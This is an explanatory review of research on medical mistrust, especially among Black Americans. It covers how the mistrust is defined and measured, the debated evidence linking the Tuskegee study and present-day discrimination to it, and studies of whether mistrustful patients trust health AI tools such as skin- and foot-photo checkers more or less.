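# Medical mistrust and community trust in AI tools for managing one's own health

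## What is medical mistrust, and which AI tools does it concern?

Medical mistrust is the belief that doctors, hospitals or the health system act against one's own interests or those of one's group. Most research on it concerns Black Americans, whom American medicine has long exploited and neglected, but it is also common among other ethnic minorities, women, LGBTQ people and people with disabilities. This mistrust can now extend to artificial intelligence (AI) tools that anyone with a phone can use at home. These tools answer health questions, interpret signals from the body and examine photographs of it.

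A woman in her sixties with type 2 diabetes might be offered a phone app that checks photos she takes of her feet for ulcers. Diabetes can cause these ulcers, which often become infected and can lead to amputation, so catching them early matters. She might ask who made the app and why before she asks how accurate it is.

Baseman, Huda and Arriaga (2026), in *Designing with Medical Mistrust*, presented a similar idea, an imaginary app, to 16 residents of two subsidized apartment buildings in a Southern US city. Nearly all were Black, and most were in their sixties or seventies. When they discussed health AI, the residents focused on the people behind it. One said, "Anything a computer does, a man told it to do." Another could not say whether to trust or mistrust such a system without knowing what its owners were using it for.

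### Mistrust, distrust and low trust

The woman with the foot app may have low trust in it simply because she knows nothing about it, so she has no reason to rely on it or to think badly of it. Someone who mistrusts medicine, by contrast, already suspects that the people offering the app have aims that conflict with her own, and a leaflet from them may do little to reassure her.

Baseman and colleagues treat medical mistrust as more than an absence of trust. Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, reached the same view after reviewing 95 publications on American populations. They identified four elements: suspicion of individual clinicians, lack of confidence in institutions, fear of exploitation and harm, and doubt about the treatments themselves. They argue that ordinary questions about trust do not detect the suspicion. In an article from the Commonwealth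 Fund, a health policy foundation, the social psychologist Laura Bogart describes mistrust more simply, as an absence of trust that providers care about patients' interests and are honest. The definition that Shukla and colleagues propose includes both suspicion and "lack of confidence", so it does not separate mistrust from low trust as clearly as their argument requires.

Many researchers use "mistrust" and "distrust" interchangeably. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* adopts a distinction in which mistrust is the belief that the other party will not act in one's interest, and distrust is an expectation of harm. Yet *Medical Mistrust in Online Cancer Communities* includes expectation of harm in the meaning of mistrust. Kuhlemeier, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric validation of a multidimensional institutional trustworthiness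 scale*, call mistrust "more individualized" and, a few lines later, "more diffuse". Richmond, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust, Mistrust, and Distrust*, found no consensus on how to define or measure any of these three concepts.

"Medical mistrust" can refer to the general belief about medicine, and "distrust" to the expectation that a particular doctor, company or app will fail or harm someone. Under these definitions, the woman can mistrust medicine without distrusting this app. Her mistrust of doctors may carry over to health AI (transfer), or it may make AI more attractive as an alternative to doctors or a check on them (substitution). Baseman and colleagues saw signs of both in the two buildings before they began their interviews.

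*Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale* (Anderson and Cintron, 2025) describes trust as the patient's willingness to rely on the health system, and trustworthiness as a characteristic of the system itself, which one could in principle assess from its error rates, safety record and openness about decisions. Patients may trust a hospital more or less than it deserves. Calibrated trust matches how reliable and well-intentioned the hospital or app really is. Much writing on the subject skips that comparison and treats mistrust as a fault in a community, such as ignorance or a "cultural barrier", for others to correct. Critics call this deficit framing, which assumes that the patient is wrong without first examining the institution.

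### What a truster judges

The woman's question about who made the app, and why, fits a model from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. In their model, she judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

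Ability is skill in a particular domain. For the foot app, it means finding ulcers in photographs, including photographs of feet like hers. A company that is good at this may still be bad at keeping the photographs secure. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good "aside from an egocentric profit motive", which here means that the makers want her to keep her feet, whatever they earn from it. Integrity means holding to principles that she finds acceptable. A firm that openly and consistently puts profit above everything has no integrity in her eyes unless she accepts that principle.

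These qualities can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust. A high accuracy figure can therefore address only her doubts about ability. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early on, because she can learn about a party's reputation from others, while evidence of its goodwill toward her in particular takes time to accumulate. Before she has any information about the party, her trust depends on her general readiness to trust people.

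The model needs some adapting to cover an app, because Mayer and colleagues had two people in a workplace in mind and limited their definition to parties who seem to act by their own will. Software has no will, and Kuhlemeier and colleagues cite research suggesting that the three qualities may matter more between people than toward organizations. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that for doctors who use AI at work, trust depends on whether the system gives consistent and reliable results, not on motives. Mayer and colleagues would not call that trust, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable too, and nobody trusts him for it. For patients, Sagona and colleagues add competence, honesty and concern for the patient's well-being, which is close to the 1995 list. The residents in the two apartment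 buildings avoided the difficulty by considering the people who program and use the software, who do have motives.

People use tools they do not trust when they lack an alternative. A patient facing a two-month wait at the nearest foot clinic may photograph her feet for an app every evening without trusting anyone behind it. Download counts are therefore poor evidence of trust.

### The tools, and the missing professional

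The foot app is one of many health self-management tools, which are apps, chatbots, sensors and image checkers that people use themselves to understand, monitor or treat a condition. General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on any subject, and people ask them about symptoms, test results and prescriptions. Because health is only one of their many uses, it is hard to say what the maker intends for a patient. An app for a specific condition has a clearer purpose. It might log blood sugar, remind the user about medicines and suggest what to change. Wearables, such as watches and skin patches, measure heart rate, glucose or other signals for hours or days, and software turns the readings into trends and alerts. An image checker gives a specific judgment about a photograph, and that judgment can be clearly wrong.

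People look for different things depending on the tool. In the research that Baseman and colleagues review, trust in health chatbots varied with the severity of the symptoms, how far users could personalize the chatbot, and the apparent race, gender and age of an on-screen character. Usefulness and privacy mattered more to users' trust in voice assistants for health than in general-purpose ones. Most such studies examined one product to make it seem more trustworthy. Few examined users' views of the institutions behind it.

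Hospitals and clinics also use AI, for example to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients often do not deal with that AI directly, as Sagona and colleagues point out. They rely on clinicians to choose it wisely and to use discretion in following its advice, much as they rely on them to operate an MRI scanner, and they may never learn that an algorithm influenced their diagnosis. The woman with the foot app, by contrast, often gets its output directly, with no professional involved. If the app reports no ulcer, she has to decide for herself whether to believe it. A wrong decision could leave a wound untreated or send her to a clinic unnecessarily.

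Someone who mistrusts doctors may be relieved to use a tool without one, but this also changes what she might be suspicious of. Some of the residents Baseman and colleagues interviewed thought less of a doctor who would need a computer's help after years of medical school. That complaint doesn't apply when the patient runs the tool herself, and her doubts are about its maker instead. In practice the two settings overlap. A clinic may hand out the app or receive the photographs, and the patient then has to judge both the clinic and the company.

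### How researchers measure mistrust

Researchers usually measure mistrust by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements. Thompson and colleagues published the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale (GBMMS) in 2004 in work on breast cancer screening. It has 12 statements, each scored from 1 to 5, covering suspicion, unequal treatment of different groups, and lack of support. One is that doctors and health workers treat people of the respondent's ethnic group like "guinea pigs". Another, scored in reverse, is that "Doctors have the best interests of people of my ethnic group in mind".

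Answers to individual statements can be more informative than the total score. In *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness*, 72 patients leaned toward agreeing that doctors do not take their group's medical complaints seriously (average score 3.4), but toward disagreeing that their group cannot trust doctors (2.7).

Shukla and colleagues count only one statement about institutions in the GBMMS and none about competence. Some of its statements assume that the respondent has had contact with health care. Knopf, Krombach and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults*, had to reword and shorten the scale to ask about medical research.

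It is also uncertain how many separate attitudes the scale measures. *Understanding Black Women's Lived Experiences of Medical Mistrust and Trust* supported the original three groupings, but in *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust*, Black adults' answers fell into two, one of negative statements and one of positive ones. The "lack of support" grouping looks especially weak. In *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, a British survey, its internal consistency was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the full scale, where 1 means that answers move together perfectly. The low figure is not very surprising, since the grouping combines doctors hiding information, doctors' intentions and the respondent's own experience of unfair treatment.

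The Medical Mistrust Index, which LaVeist and colleagues introduced in 2000, comes closer to the questions people ask about an app. Anderson and Cintron list the seven statements in its short form, including that health care organizations care more about making money than about people, that mistakes are common, and that organizations "don't always keep your information totally private". Shukla and colleagues describe the index as covering perceived racism, but none of the seven statements mentions race or any other group. All seven are criticisms, so a respondent who tends to agree with any statement will score as highly mistrustful. Baseman and colleagues dropped the index at one of their two buildings after a resident leader there found its language insensitive.

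A third family of questionnaires measures distrust of the health care system. The original version had ten statements, and *Affordability, negative experiences, perceived racism, and health care system distrust* gives examples about secret medical experiments and the privacy of records. *Translation and Validation of the Korean Version* lists the revised version's nine statements, which separate distrust of competence ("The Health Care System makes too many mistakes") from distrust of values ("The Health Care System lies to make money"). This division is roughly the 1995 model with goodwill and integrity merged. The revised version has no statement about privacy and only one about race. It also asks about the health care system as a whole, so its scores cannot distinguish a respondent who trusts her doctor but not her insurer from one who trusts her insurer but not her doctor.

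None of these scales mentions software, and a phone company or an AI developer is not obviously a "health care organization". A high score may therefore be a poor predictor of how someone will regard a given tool. In a 2021 survey of 4,100 US adults, Anderson and Cintron found that scores on the Medical Mistrust Index correlated only weakly (0.14) with trust in the parties involved in developing and distributing COVID-19 vaccines. Their own five-statement scale of perceived trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.71 with that trust.

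Mistrust scores differ by race. Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, surveyed 833 people with newly diagnosed liver cancer at four health systems in Texas and Florida between 2018 and 2023. They counted mistrust as high when a patient's average answer on the GBMMS was above 3, the midpoint. Mistrust was high in 14.2% of Black, 3.3% of Hispanic and 0.7% of White patients. After adjustment for age, gender, education and employment, the odds of high mistrust were about 19 times as high for Black as for White patients (95% confidence interval 4 to 88). A gap seems clear, but its size is very uncertain. The interval is wide because only about two of the 299 White patients had high mistrust. The adjustment also left out where patients were treated, although nearly two-thirds of the Black patients and only a sixth of the White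 patients came from a single safety-net system in Dallas.

Most Black patients in the survey fell below the cut-off, but milder doubts were more common. Of the Black patients, 22.6% thought that doctors hide information from their group, compared with 13.9% of Hispanic and 5.5% of White patients. The cut-off is a convention, and *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU* describes a newer questionnaire that has none. The figures also don't give a general rate for Black Americans. The 72 seriously ill patients averaged 36.6 out of 60 on the same scale, or just over 3 per statement, which is about the level that Al-Hasan and colleagues counted as high. Everyone in the Al-Hasan survey had reached a hospital and received a diagnosis, so it missed people whose mistrust had kept them away from doctors altogether. Some of those people may be the most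 likely to try an app first.

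## Does past discrimination explain mistrust today?

Explanations of medical mistrust usually begin with history, especially the Tuskegee syphilis study. It is hard to show that past abuses are why people mistrust doctors today, because the communities that suffered them have continued to receive worse care, and either cause could produce the same answers on a questionnaire.

### The American record

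Under slavery, doctors tested drugs, vaccines and operations on people who had no power to refuse. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also describe medical institutions before the Civil War that obtained Black bodies for dissection by kidnapping people or denying treatment to the sick (*Medical mistrust in racial minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). Marion Sims, a surgeon who experimented on enslaved women, became known as the "father of modern gynecology". In the twentieth century, doctors sterilized Black women in the South without their consent, often enough that the operation was nicknamed the "Mississippi appendectomy".

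The Tuskegee study ran from 1932 to 1972. The US Public Health Service recruited about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis, to observe the disease untreated. Staff told the men they had "bad blood" and let them believe they were receiving treatment. The men got hot meals and burial money for taking part. Penicillin became the standard treatment by the mid-1940s, but the staff withheld it and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. Other physicians could have known this because the researchers published updates in medical journals, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. The general public learned of it in 1972 from a report by Jean Heller of the Associated Press. By then most of the victims were dead, many from syphilis. In 1974, Congress passed the National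 Research Act, a law on research ethics.

Hospitals also segregated their ordinary patients. In April 1966, three-quarters of Southern hospitals still had separate wings for Black people. They integrated by that July because President Johnson had made integration a condition of payment from Medicare, the new public insurance for older Americans. A woman in her sixties today was a small child then, and her parents would have known the segregated hospitals well.

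### The effect of the 1972 disclosure

Most Americans learned about the Tuskegee study at the same time, so economists can look for a change in behavior afterward. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, looked for one among people aged 45 to 74, who often need regular care for chronic illness. They expected the news to affect older Black men living near Tuskegee most, because these men resembled the victims.

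Their method takes three differences. They first measure how Black men's doctor visits, or deaths, changed after 1972. They then subtract the change among white men in the same places, which removes the effect of anything that affected all men there, such as a new clinic. Finally, they test whether the remaining difference is larger closer to Macon County, where Tuskegee is. They repeat the calculation with Black women instead of white men to remove the effect of anything that affected Black residents of both sexes, such as the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

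For every 680 kilometers closer they lived to Tuskegee, Black men had 1.29 fewer contacts with a doctor per year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, or 20 to 30% of their average before the disclosure. They also became less likely to enter a hospital but stayed longer when they did, which is consistent with arriving sicker. Deaths from chronic disease among Black men rose by about 5% relative to white men and 9% relative to Black women for every 810 kilometers closer to Tuskegee.

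Alsan and Wanamaker calculated from these figures that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years. In 1980, a white man of that age could expect to live another 29.6 years and a Black man another 25.6, so a loss of 1.4 years would be about 35% of the gap. In the version published in 2018, they estimated a loss of up to 1.5 years.

Several details fit their account. The drop in visits was larger among Black men with less schooling, who had more in common with the sharecroppers in the study. Black veterans, who had dealt with doctors in the military, reacted less than other Black men. Visits to dentists did not fall, and children and Black women did not show the same pattern.

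The evidence on mistrust is weaker than the evidence on doctor visits. The national survey Alsan and Wanamaker used had no question about trust in doctors until 1998, so it cannot show whether mistrust rose in 1972. In the 1998 answers, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee mistrusted doctors more. But when Alsan and Wanamaker measured distance from other places instead, about a quarter of those places gave an equally strong result in one of the two tests they report, compared with 8% for doctor visits.

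Their data on visits begin only in 1969, and the pattern that year already differed from 1972. They also left out Los Angeles and San Francisco, where most Black Westerners lived, because distance did not seem to work as a measure of exposure there. A different measure, the share of a place's Black migrants who had come from Alabama, gave similar results with those cities included.

The national figure of 1.4 years depends on an assumption about how large the effect was far from Alabama. The method removes any change common to Black men everywhere, so it can only show how the effect varied with distance.

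The pediatrician Aaron Carroll raised other doubts in *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (The New York Times, 2016). He found it hard to believe that Black men and women had not shared their fears with each other. Alsan and Wanamaker reply that most women had already dealt with doctors during childbirth, and they assume that such experience teaches patients that most doctors are trustworthy. That assumption is questionable in a region where some women had been sterilized without their consent.

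Carroll also pointed out that a circle around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men might have fared worse for many reasons, including doctors who turned them away. The comparison with Black women partly answers this objection, because any other cause must have harmed older Black men but not Black women in the same places, and must have begun around 1972. Unemployment and imprisonment are obvious candidates, but including them in the analysis barely changed the estimates.

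Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reexamined the data and rejected the finding on deaths, citing "unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty empirical methods". The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Alsan and Wanamaker compare it with research in which access to a community health center cut adult deaths by at most 2%. Their estimates for deaths from all causes are 3.4 to 6.8% per 810 kilometers, and it would be surprising if news of a study raised deaths by more than a local health center cut them. A fall in doctor visits is easier to believe, since a man can stop seeing his doctor as soon as he hears the news.

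### Does knowing about Tuskegee matter?

Knowing about the Tuskegee study did not predict mistrust of medical care in a telephone survey of 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore (Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist, 2005, *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care*). If remembering the study caused today's mistrust, people who knew about it should have been more mistrustful than people who didn't. Black respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents, but they were no more likely to know about the study. Alsan and Wanamaker give the survey little weight, noting that critics have faulted its methods.

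Even if the survey is sound, history could still matter. A Black respondent and a white respondent may know the same facts about Tuskegee but draw different conclusions about how their own doctors will treat them. People can also learn caution without knowing the history behind it, for example from a grandmother who avoided the county hospital and never explained why. *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* found that more people have a vague impression of the Tuskegee study than can name or describe it.

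People may also remember past discrimination inexactly. In *Medical Mistrust on Prostate Cancer Screening* (Malika, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), one African American man said that researchers had injected 40 Black men with syphilis. In fact, there were hundreds of men, and the researchers did not infect them. But he was right that doctors had reassured sick Black men while leaving them untreated, which is the part relevant to whether to trust a doctor.

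### Three groups of Black men

Malika's team also surveyed 498 men at health fairs between 2018 and 2020, of whom 231 were African American, 176 were Caribbean immigrants and 91 were African immigrants. The men answered the seven-statement Medical Mistrust Index, on which totals run from 7 to 28. Caribbean immigrants averaged 18.8, African Americans 17.8 and African immigrants 17.5. These averages are close, and only the gap between Caribbean immigrants and African Americans was statistically significant. Neither immigrant group was significantly less mistrustful than African Americans, although they should have been if American history were the main cause of mistrust, because their families came from elsewhere.

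However, the men gave different reasons for their mistrust. In the interviews and focus groups that followed, about 90% of African Americans cited the unfair treatment of Black people in American history, and Tuskegee still mattered to them. About 80% of Caribbean men also mentioned history, but stressed that doctors never treat Black people well. Among African immigrants, 80% traced their mistrust to colonialism. One recalled that people had refused condoms during HIV campaigns because they believed the condoms carried a virus.

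So people can be similarly mistrustful without Tuskegee. But the comparison does not separate the effects of past discrimination from those of present discrimination. Most of the Caribbean men had moved to the United States by the age of ten, so they had been Black patients in American clinics for most of their lives. People asked why they mistrust doctors may also give their community's usual explanation, whether or not it caused their mistrust.

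More mistrustful men were more likely to have ever had a blood test for prostate cancer, with odds 11% higher for each additional point on the index. Some men said they had to look after themselves because the medical system would not, and many said that a relative's cancer had overridden their doubts. But Malika and colleagues recruited participants at events that offered free testing, so they probably missed the men who most avoid it. They also asked only whether a man had ever had the test, so for some men a bad experience of screening may have caused the mistrust.

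### Colonial medicine and a sham vaccination drive

The African immigrants' explanation has some independent support. Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial teams traveled through Central Africa to treat and prevent sleeping sickness. They examined villagers by force and injected them with drugs that had severe, sometimes fatal side effects. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) used archival records to compare places the teams visited often with places they seldom visited.

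Decades later, children in the heavily visited places were less likely to be vaccinated, and people there were more likely to refuse a blood test from survey workers. The World Bank's health projects also did worse in these areas, but its other projects did not, which suggests that people were suspicious of medicine in particular rather than of outsiders in general. The teams went where they expected sleeping sickness rather than choosing villages at random, so the result depends on how well Lowes and Montero adjusted for earlier differences between places.

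A more recent abuse took place in Pakistan, where the public learned in July 2011 that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born at different times in districts with varying support for Islamist parties. Vaccination fell further after the disclosure in districts where that support was stronger.

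Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. The vaccines in ordinary clinics were as good as before, but parents had new reason to doubt the good intentions of the people offering them, which Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. These two cases make it more believable that the Tuskegee disclosure kept some men away from doctors, but they do not help to establish how many.

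### Present treatment

Some historians think the focus on Tuskegee is misleading. Susan Reverby, a leading expert on the study, told Carroll that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. Alice Dreger, a historian of medicine, wrote to him that African Americans who distrust health care "don't have to look back 40 years" for reasons. In interviews with Baseman and colleagues, few residents named historical events.

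Current care gives Black patients reasons for mistrust. Baseman and colleagues note that those with diabetes are more likely than other patients to have an amputation instead of a procedure to save the limb. A woman who knows someone this has happened to may be wary of a clinic that offers her a foot app, even if she knows nothing about past discrimination. Black Americans also die of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at higher rates than white Americans. Yet *They don't care to study it* cites research finding that Black patients with the disease survive longer than white patients when they receive equal care. In the prostate study, men who reported more everyday discrimination were also more mistrustful of health care organizations.

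Personal experience does not explain all of the mistrust. In Al-Hasan and colleagues' survey of liver cancer patients, 12.2% of Black patients said that doctors had treated them poorly or unfairly because of their race. But 20.9% thought that doctors did not take Black patients' complaints seriously, so some of that 20.9% must have been judging by what had happened to other people.

Mistrust may also affect how patients perceive their care. *Quantifiable Cross-cultural Research on Medical Mistrust is Necessary* describes work by LaVeist and colleagues in which mistrustful patients were less satisfied with their care, and mistrust accounted for the link between race and satisfaction. A doctor who hurries through an appointment may seem busy to one patient and contemptuous to another who grew up hearing about segregated hospitals. When mistrustful patients report worse treatment, it is therefore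 hard to know whether the mistrust or the worse treatment came first.

### Trust as a stock

The past and present may together explain mistrust today. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, built a computer simulation that treats trust as a stock, a quantity that builds up and drains over time. They developed it through monthly video calls with people interested in data and racial justice. It simulates Black and white Americans who develop an unnamed disease and may go for screening, where an algorithm helps make the diagnosis.

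Trust depends on two other stocks, the community's memories of successful treatments and its memories of deaths that people blame on poor care. Both fade over time, but the model gives memories of deaths twice as long to fade because participants felt from their own lives that people remember bad events longer. Trust rises or falls with the share of remembered experiences that are good. A separate term covers all other influences on trust.

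When trust is higher, more people go for screening, accept treatment, and return for a second opinion if the first test missed the disease. Some of them get better, which adds to the memory of good care and raises trust again. But more screening also means more missed cases, and the deaths that follow lower trust.

Kuhlberg and colleagues set the normal forgetting time at 5 years for good experiences, which makes it 10 for deaths. In the usual form of such models, a stock of memories with a forgetting time of T years loses 1/T of its contents each year, so it levels off at T times the yearly additions. If a community sees one successful treatment and one death a year, it ends up with 5 good memories and 10 bad ones, so only a third are good. It would need two successes for every death to reach half.

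The same arithmetic limits how long an old abuse can sustain mistrust on its own. Once no new deaths are added, the share of a memory that remains after t years is e^(−t/T), where T is the forgetting time. With a forgetting time of 10 years, less than 1% of the memory of deaths in 1972 would be left by 2020, and with 20 years about 9%. To represent Tuskegee and similar abuses, Kuhlberg and colleagues started Black Americans with more remembered deaths and less trust. If forgetting works roughly as they assume, that initial difference could not last half a century unless something kept adding to it, such as new bad treatment or families retelling the old stories. This combination of old abuses and later reinforcement fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, but the forgetting times are guesses. Kuhlberg and colleagues did not fit the simulation to historical data, and they warn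 that its behavior depends on how they modeled trust.

They then simulated changes over 20 years. A campaign that raised screening by 15% increased the share of Black Americans who received treatment by only about 2%, and their trust by half a percentage point, because the algorithm missed as many cases as before. Publicity for good experiences, which made those memories last 8 years instead of 5, had a similar effect on treatment but raised trust much more. Because it didn't improve anyone's care, such publicity could also lead people to trust a health system more than it deserves.

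Collecting more data to train the algorithm also increased treatment. But Black patients in the simulation trusted medicine less, so fewer of them came back after a missed diagnosis, and fewer of the algorithm's mistakes were discovered. The algorithm therefore seemed to work better for Black patients than for white patients when it actually worked worse. If the developers stopped collecting data on each group once the results looked acceptable, they stopped too early for Black patients. The maker of a foot app could make the same mistake by judging the app by the number of complaints, since a user who gives up on medicine after a missed ulcer may never report it.

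## Do people who mistrust doctors trust health AI less, or more?

The same person can show both transfer (mistrust of doctors extending to health AI) and substitution (mistrust of doctors making AI more attractive), though the two seem like opposites. Suppose a patient trusts doctors much less than other patients do, and trusts a foot app slightly less. If researchers ask her to rate the app, she will rate it slightly lower than other patients do, which will look like transfer. If they ask her to choose between the app and a doctor, she may pick the app, which will look like substitution. So the results depend a good deal on what the researchers asked.

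### Rating a dermatologist and an algorithm

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, collected ratings of both a doctor and an AI. They recruited Black and white Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online site for small paid tasks. After exclusions, 187 participants remained, 45% of them Black. Participants completed the GBMMS, which measures mistrust of how medicine treats one's own group. A week later, they imagined using a new skin cancer screening service that the American Academy of Dermatology was promoting. They would photograph their skin, upload the pictures to a website and get the results by email.

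Lee and Rich randomly assigned participants to read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine the photos. The two descriptions were otherwise nearly identical, and each said that the examiner had learned from "an extensive dataset of images". Participants then rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. The researchers split participants at the median mistrust score and compared the average ratings in each half.

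| Participants | Trust in the algorithm | Trust in the dermatologist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mistrust | 4.98 | 5.78 | 0.80 |
| Higher mistrust | 4.66 | 5.01 | 0.35 |

People with lower mistrust clearly trusted the dermatologist more than the AI. Among people with higher mistrust, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of fairness followed the same pattern. Lee and Rich conclude that people who mistrust medicine consider the AI and the dermatologist equally trustworthy.

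The numbers don't quite establish this. The higher-mistrust half had only 88 people, so a real preference for the dermatologist could have gone undetected. Lee and Rich also tested each half separately and did not report whether the two differences, 0.80 and 0.35, were significantly different from each other. Based on their standard errors, the gap of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.36, which suggests that chance could easily account for it.

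Trust in the dermatologist was 0.77 points lower among the more mistrustful participants than among the less mistrustful, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their trust in the algorithm was 0.32 points lower, which could be due to chance. So the more mistrustful participants trusted the doctor less and perhaps the AI slightly less, and there is no sign that they trusted the AI more. Lee and Rich describe them as finding both "equally untrustworthy", but their average trust in each was above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

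The scenario may also have encouraged participants to extend their mistrust of doctors to the algorithm. A medical association backed both the dermatologist and the algorithm, so a participant who suspected organized medicine had a reason to doubt both.

### Two beliefs about AI among mistrustful patients

Lee and Rich then interviewed 21 people, 15 of them Black, most with fairly high mistrust scores. Six thought that AI could not be unfair. Three of the six added that doctors were biased against Black people and that AI might avoid this bias. Before the interviewers raised the subject, six others worried that AI would itself be biased. All six were Black and had medium or high mistrust. One said that computer systems in general "tend to be biased towards Black people".

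This disagreement may explain the experiment's weak result. If mistrust of doctors attracts some people to AI and makes others suspicious of it, the two effects will partly cancel in an average. The two groups differ in what they believe about AI, which the GBMMS does not measure.

The interviewers also showed everyone four descriptions of the same AI. The plainest was the one used in the experiment. Another added that the algorithm was trained on 129,450 images and performed as well as 21 dermatologists, and everyone found those figures somewhat reassuring. Of the other two, one added a general promise of fairness and the other a specific commitment against racial and other discrimination. Fifteen of the 21 interviewees preferred the specific commitment.

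However, the promise of fairness made one woman worry more, because she had not thought before that an AI could be unfair. The man with the highest mistrust score called the commitment against discrimination "lip service" unless the makers gave the tool to Black people for free, or at least tested it in clinical trials in their neighborhoods. He wanted evidence of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity, which a statement from the maker could not provide.

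### Trust in health systems that use AI

The evidence that mistrust carries over to AI is clearer when the question is about a hospital or clinic using it. *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a June and July 2023 survey of 2,039 US adults from a panel designed to represent the country. About 66% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and about 58% had low trust in it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them.

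People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting. Their odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly were 0.66 times those of other people (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92), and their odds of trusting it to protect them from harm were 0.57 times as high (0.40 to 0.81). If a third of patients who had never faced discrimination trusted the system to use AI responsibly, an odds ratio of 0.66 would mean that about a quarter of otherwise similar patients who had faced it did.

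These figures are adjusted for general trust in the health care system. People with high general trust had about four times the odds of trusting the system with AI. Discrimination probably lowers general trust too, so the adjusted figures may understate its full effect.

Knowing more about AI made no clear difference to trust. Nong and Platt asked people whether AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. Those who answered correctly had slightly higher odds of trusting the system, but the difference could be due to chance. This counts against a common form of deficit framing, the view that patients distrust medical AI because they don't understand it. But a single true-or-false question is a crude test of knowledge, and the data are compatible with a modest effect.

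Black respondents were no less trusting than white respondents who had the same general trust and gave the same answer about discrimination. They were slightly more trusting on protection from harm (odds ratio 1.37). Because the comparison adjusts for general trust and discrimination, it does not show that Black Americans trust medical AI more overall. It does suggest that past treatment and trust in the system matter more than race does after this adjustment.

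A smaller survey of Black women also fits the idea that mistrust carries over to AI. It covered attitudes to AI, mistrust of institutions, and trauma passed down through families. Brookings, a policy research organization, describes the result in *Beyond the blank slate* as "profound and justified skepticism" rather than fear of technology. The women completed the survey online for a chance to win a gift card, so they may not be typical of Black women in general.

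Nong and Platt's questions could hardly have detected people substituting AI for doctors, because a woman who would rather ask a chatbot than her clinic might still say she does not trust the clinic to use AI. Their results apply directly to a foot app her clinic supplies, but less to one she finds herself.

### AI as armor against biased care

Substitution came up often in workshops with Black adults in a Southeastern US city in 2024. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (*Promise or Peril?*, 2026) surveyed 18 people, then held group discussions with 16 of them. In one session, the researchers showed videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that detects pain from a patient's face.

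One man thought that, given the history, Black people were more willing to trust a "faceless, nameless" system than to trust white providers. Another participant wanted "something to check the doc". A woman suggested that AI could follow up on whether a patient had received the care she needed. Parker and colleagues call this use of AI "armor", meaning protection against biased care. Its value depends on the patient expecting unfair treatment, unlike that of the accuracy and efficiency developers usually promise.

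After the researchers explained to participants that AI can be biased, one man still thought he would have "better chances" with AI than with a white doctor. He could accept that AI is biased and still prefer it if he expected his doctor to be more biased.

He might have chosen differently with another doctor. A Black woman with high mistrust told Lee and Rich that doctors had mostly treated her fairly, explaining that she lived in a Black community and had mainly seen Black or other minority doctors. She may have had little reason to replace her own doctor with an app, even if she mistrusted medicine in general.

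One participant in the Google workshops doubted that AI could protect patients at all. She said the software in the video might correctly detect that a Black patient was in pain, but "the AI is not giving the person the medicine". Her objection was that the staff, whom she didn't trust, would still decide what to do. Parker and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary transfer, in which a person assumes that the software is as bad as the staff.

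Her objection is weaker for a tool that people use at home, but it still applies. The woman with the foot app can check her feet without asking anyone. If the app finds an ulcer, though, she needs a clinician to treat it, and that clinician may dismiss the app's result. The photograph may help her insist on an examination.

Even when people use a tool alone, they may still see it as part of the medical system they want to avoid. Another woman in the workshops said that most people her age would not trust a mental health app because they would suspect that a therapist was reading it, or fear being "locked up".

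These participants were probably more favorable to AI than most Black Americans. The researchers recruited from people who had agreed to hear about Google's studies. Of the 147 who responded, 47 met the criteria, which included an interest in racial equity in health and some familiarity with either AI or health work. Thirteen of the 18 participants already wanted to use AI in their daily lives, and four worked in health care. All three researchers work for Google, which develops AI, so participants may also have been reluctant to criticize AI in front of them.

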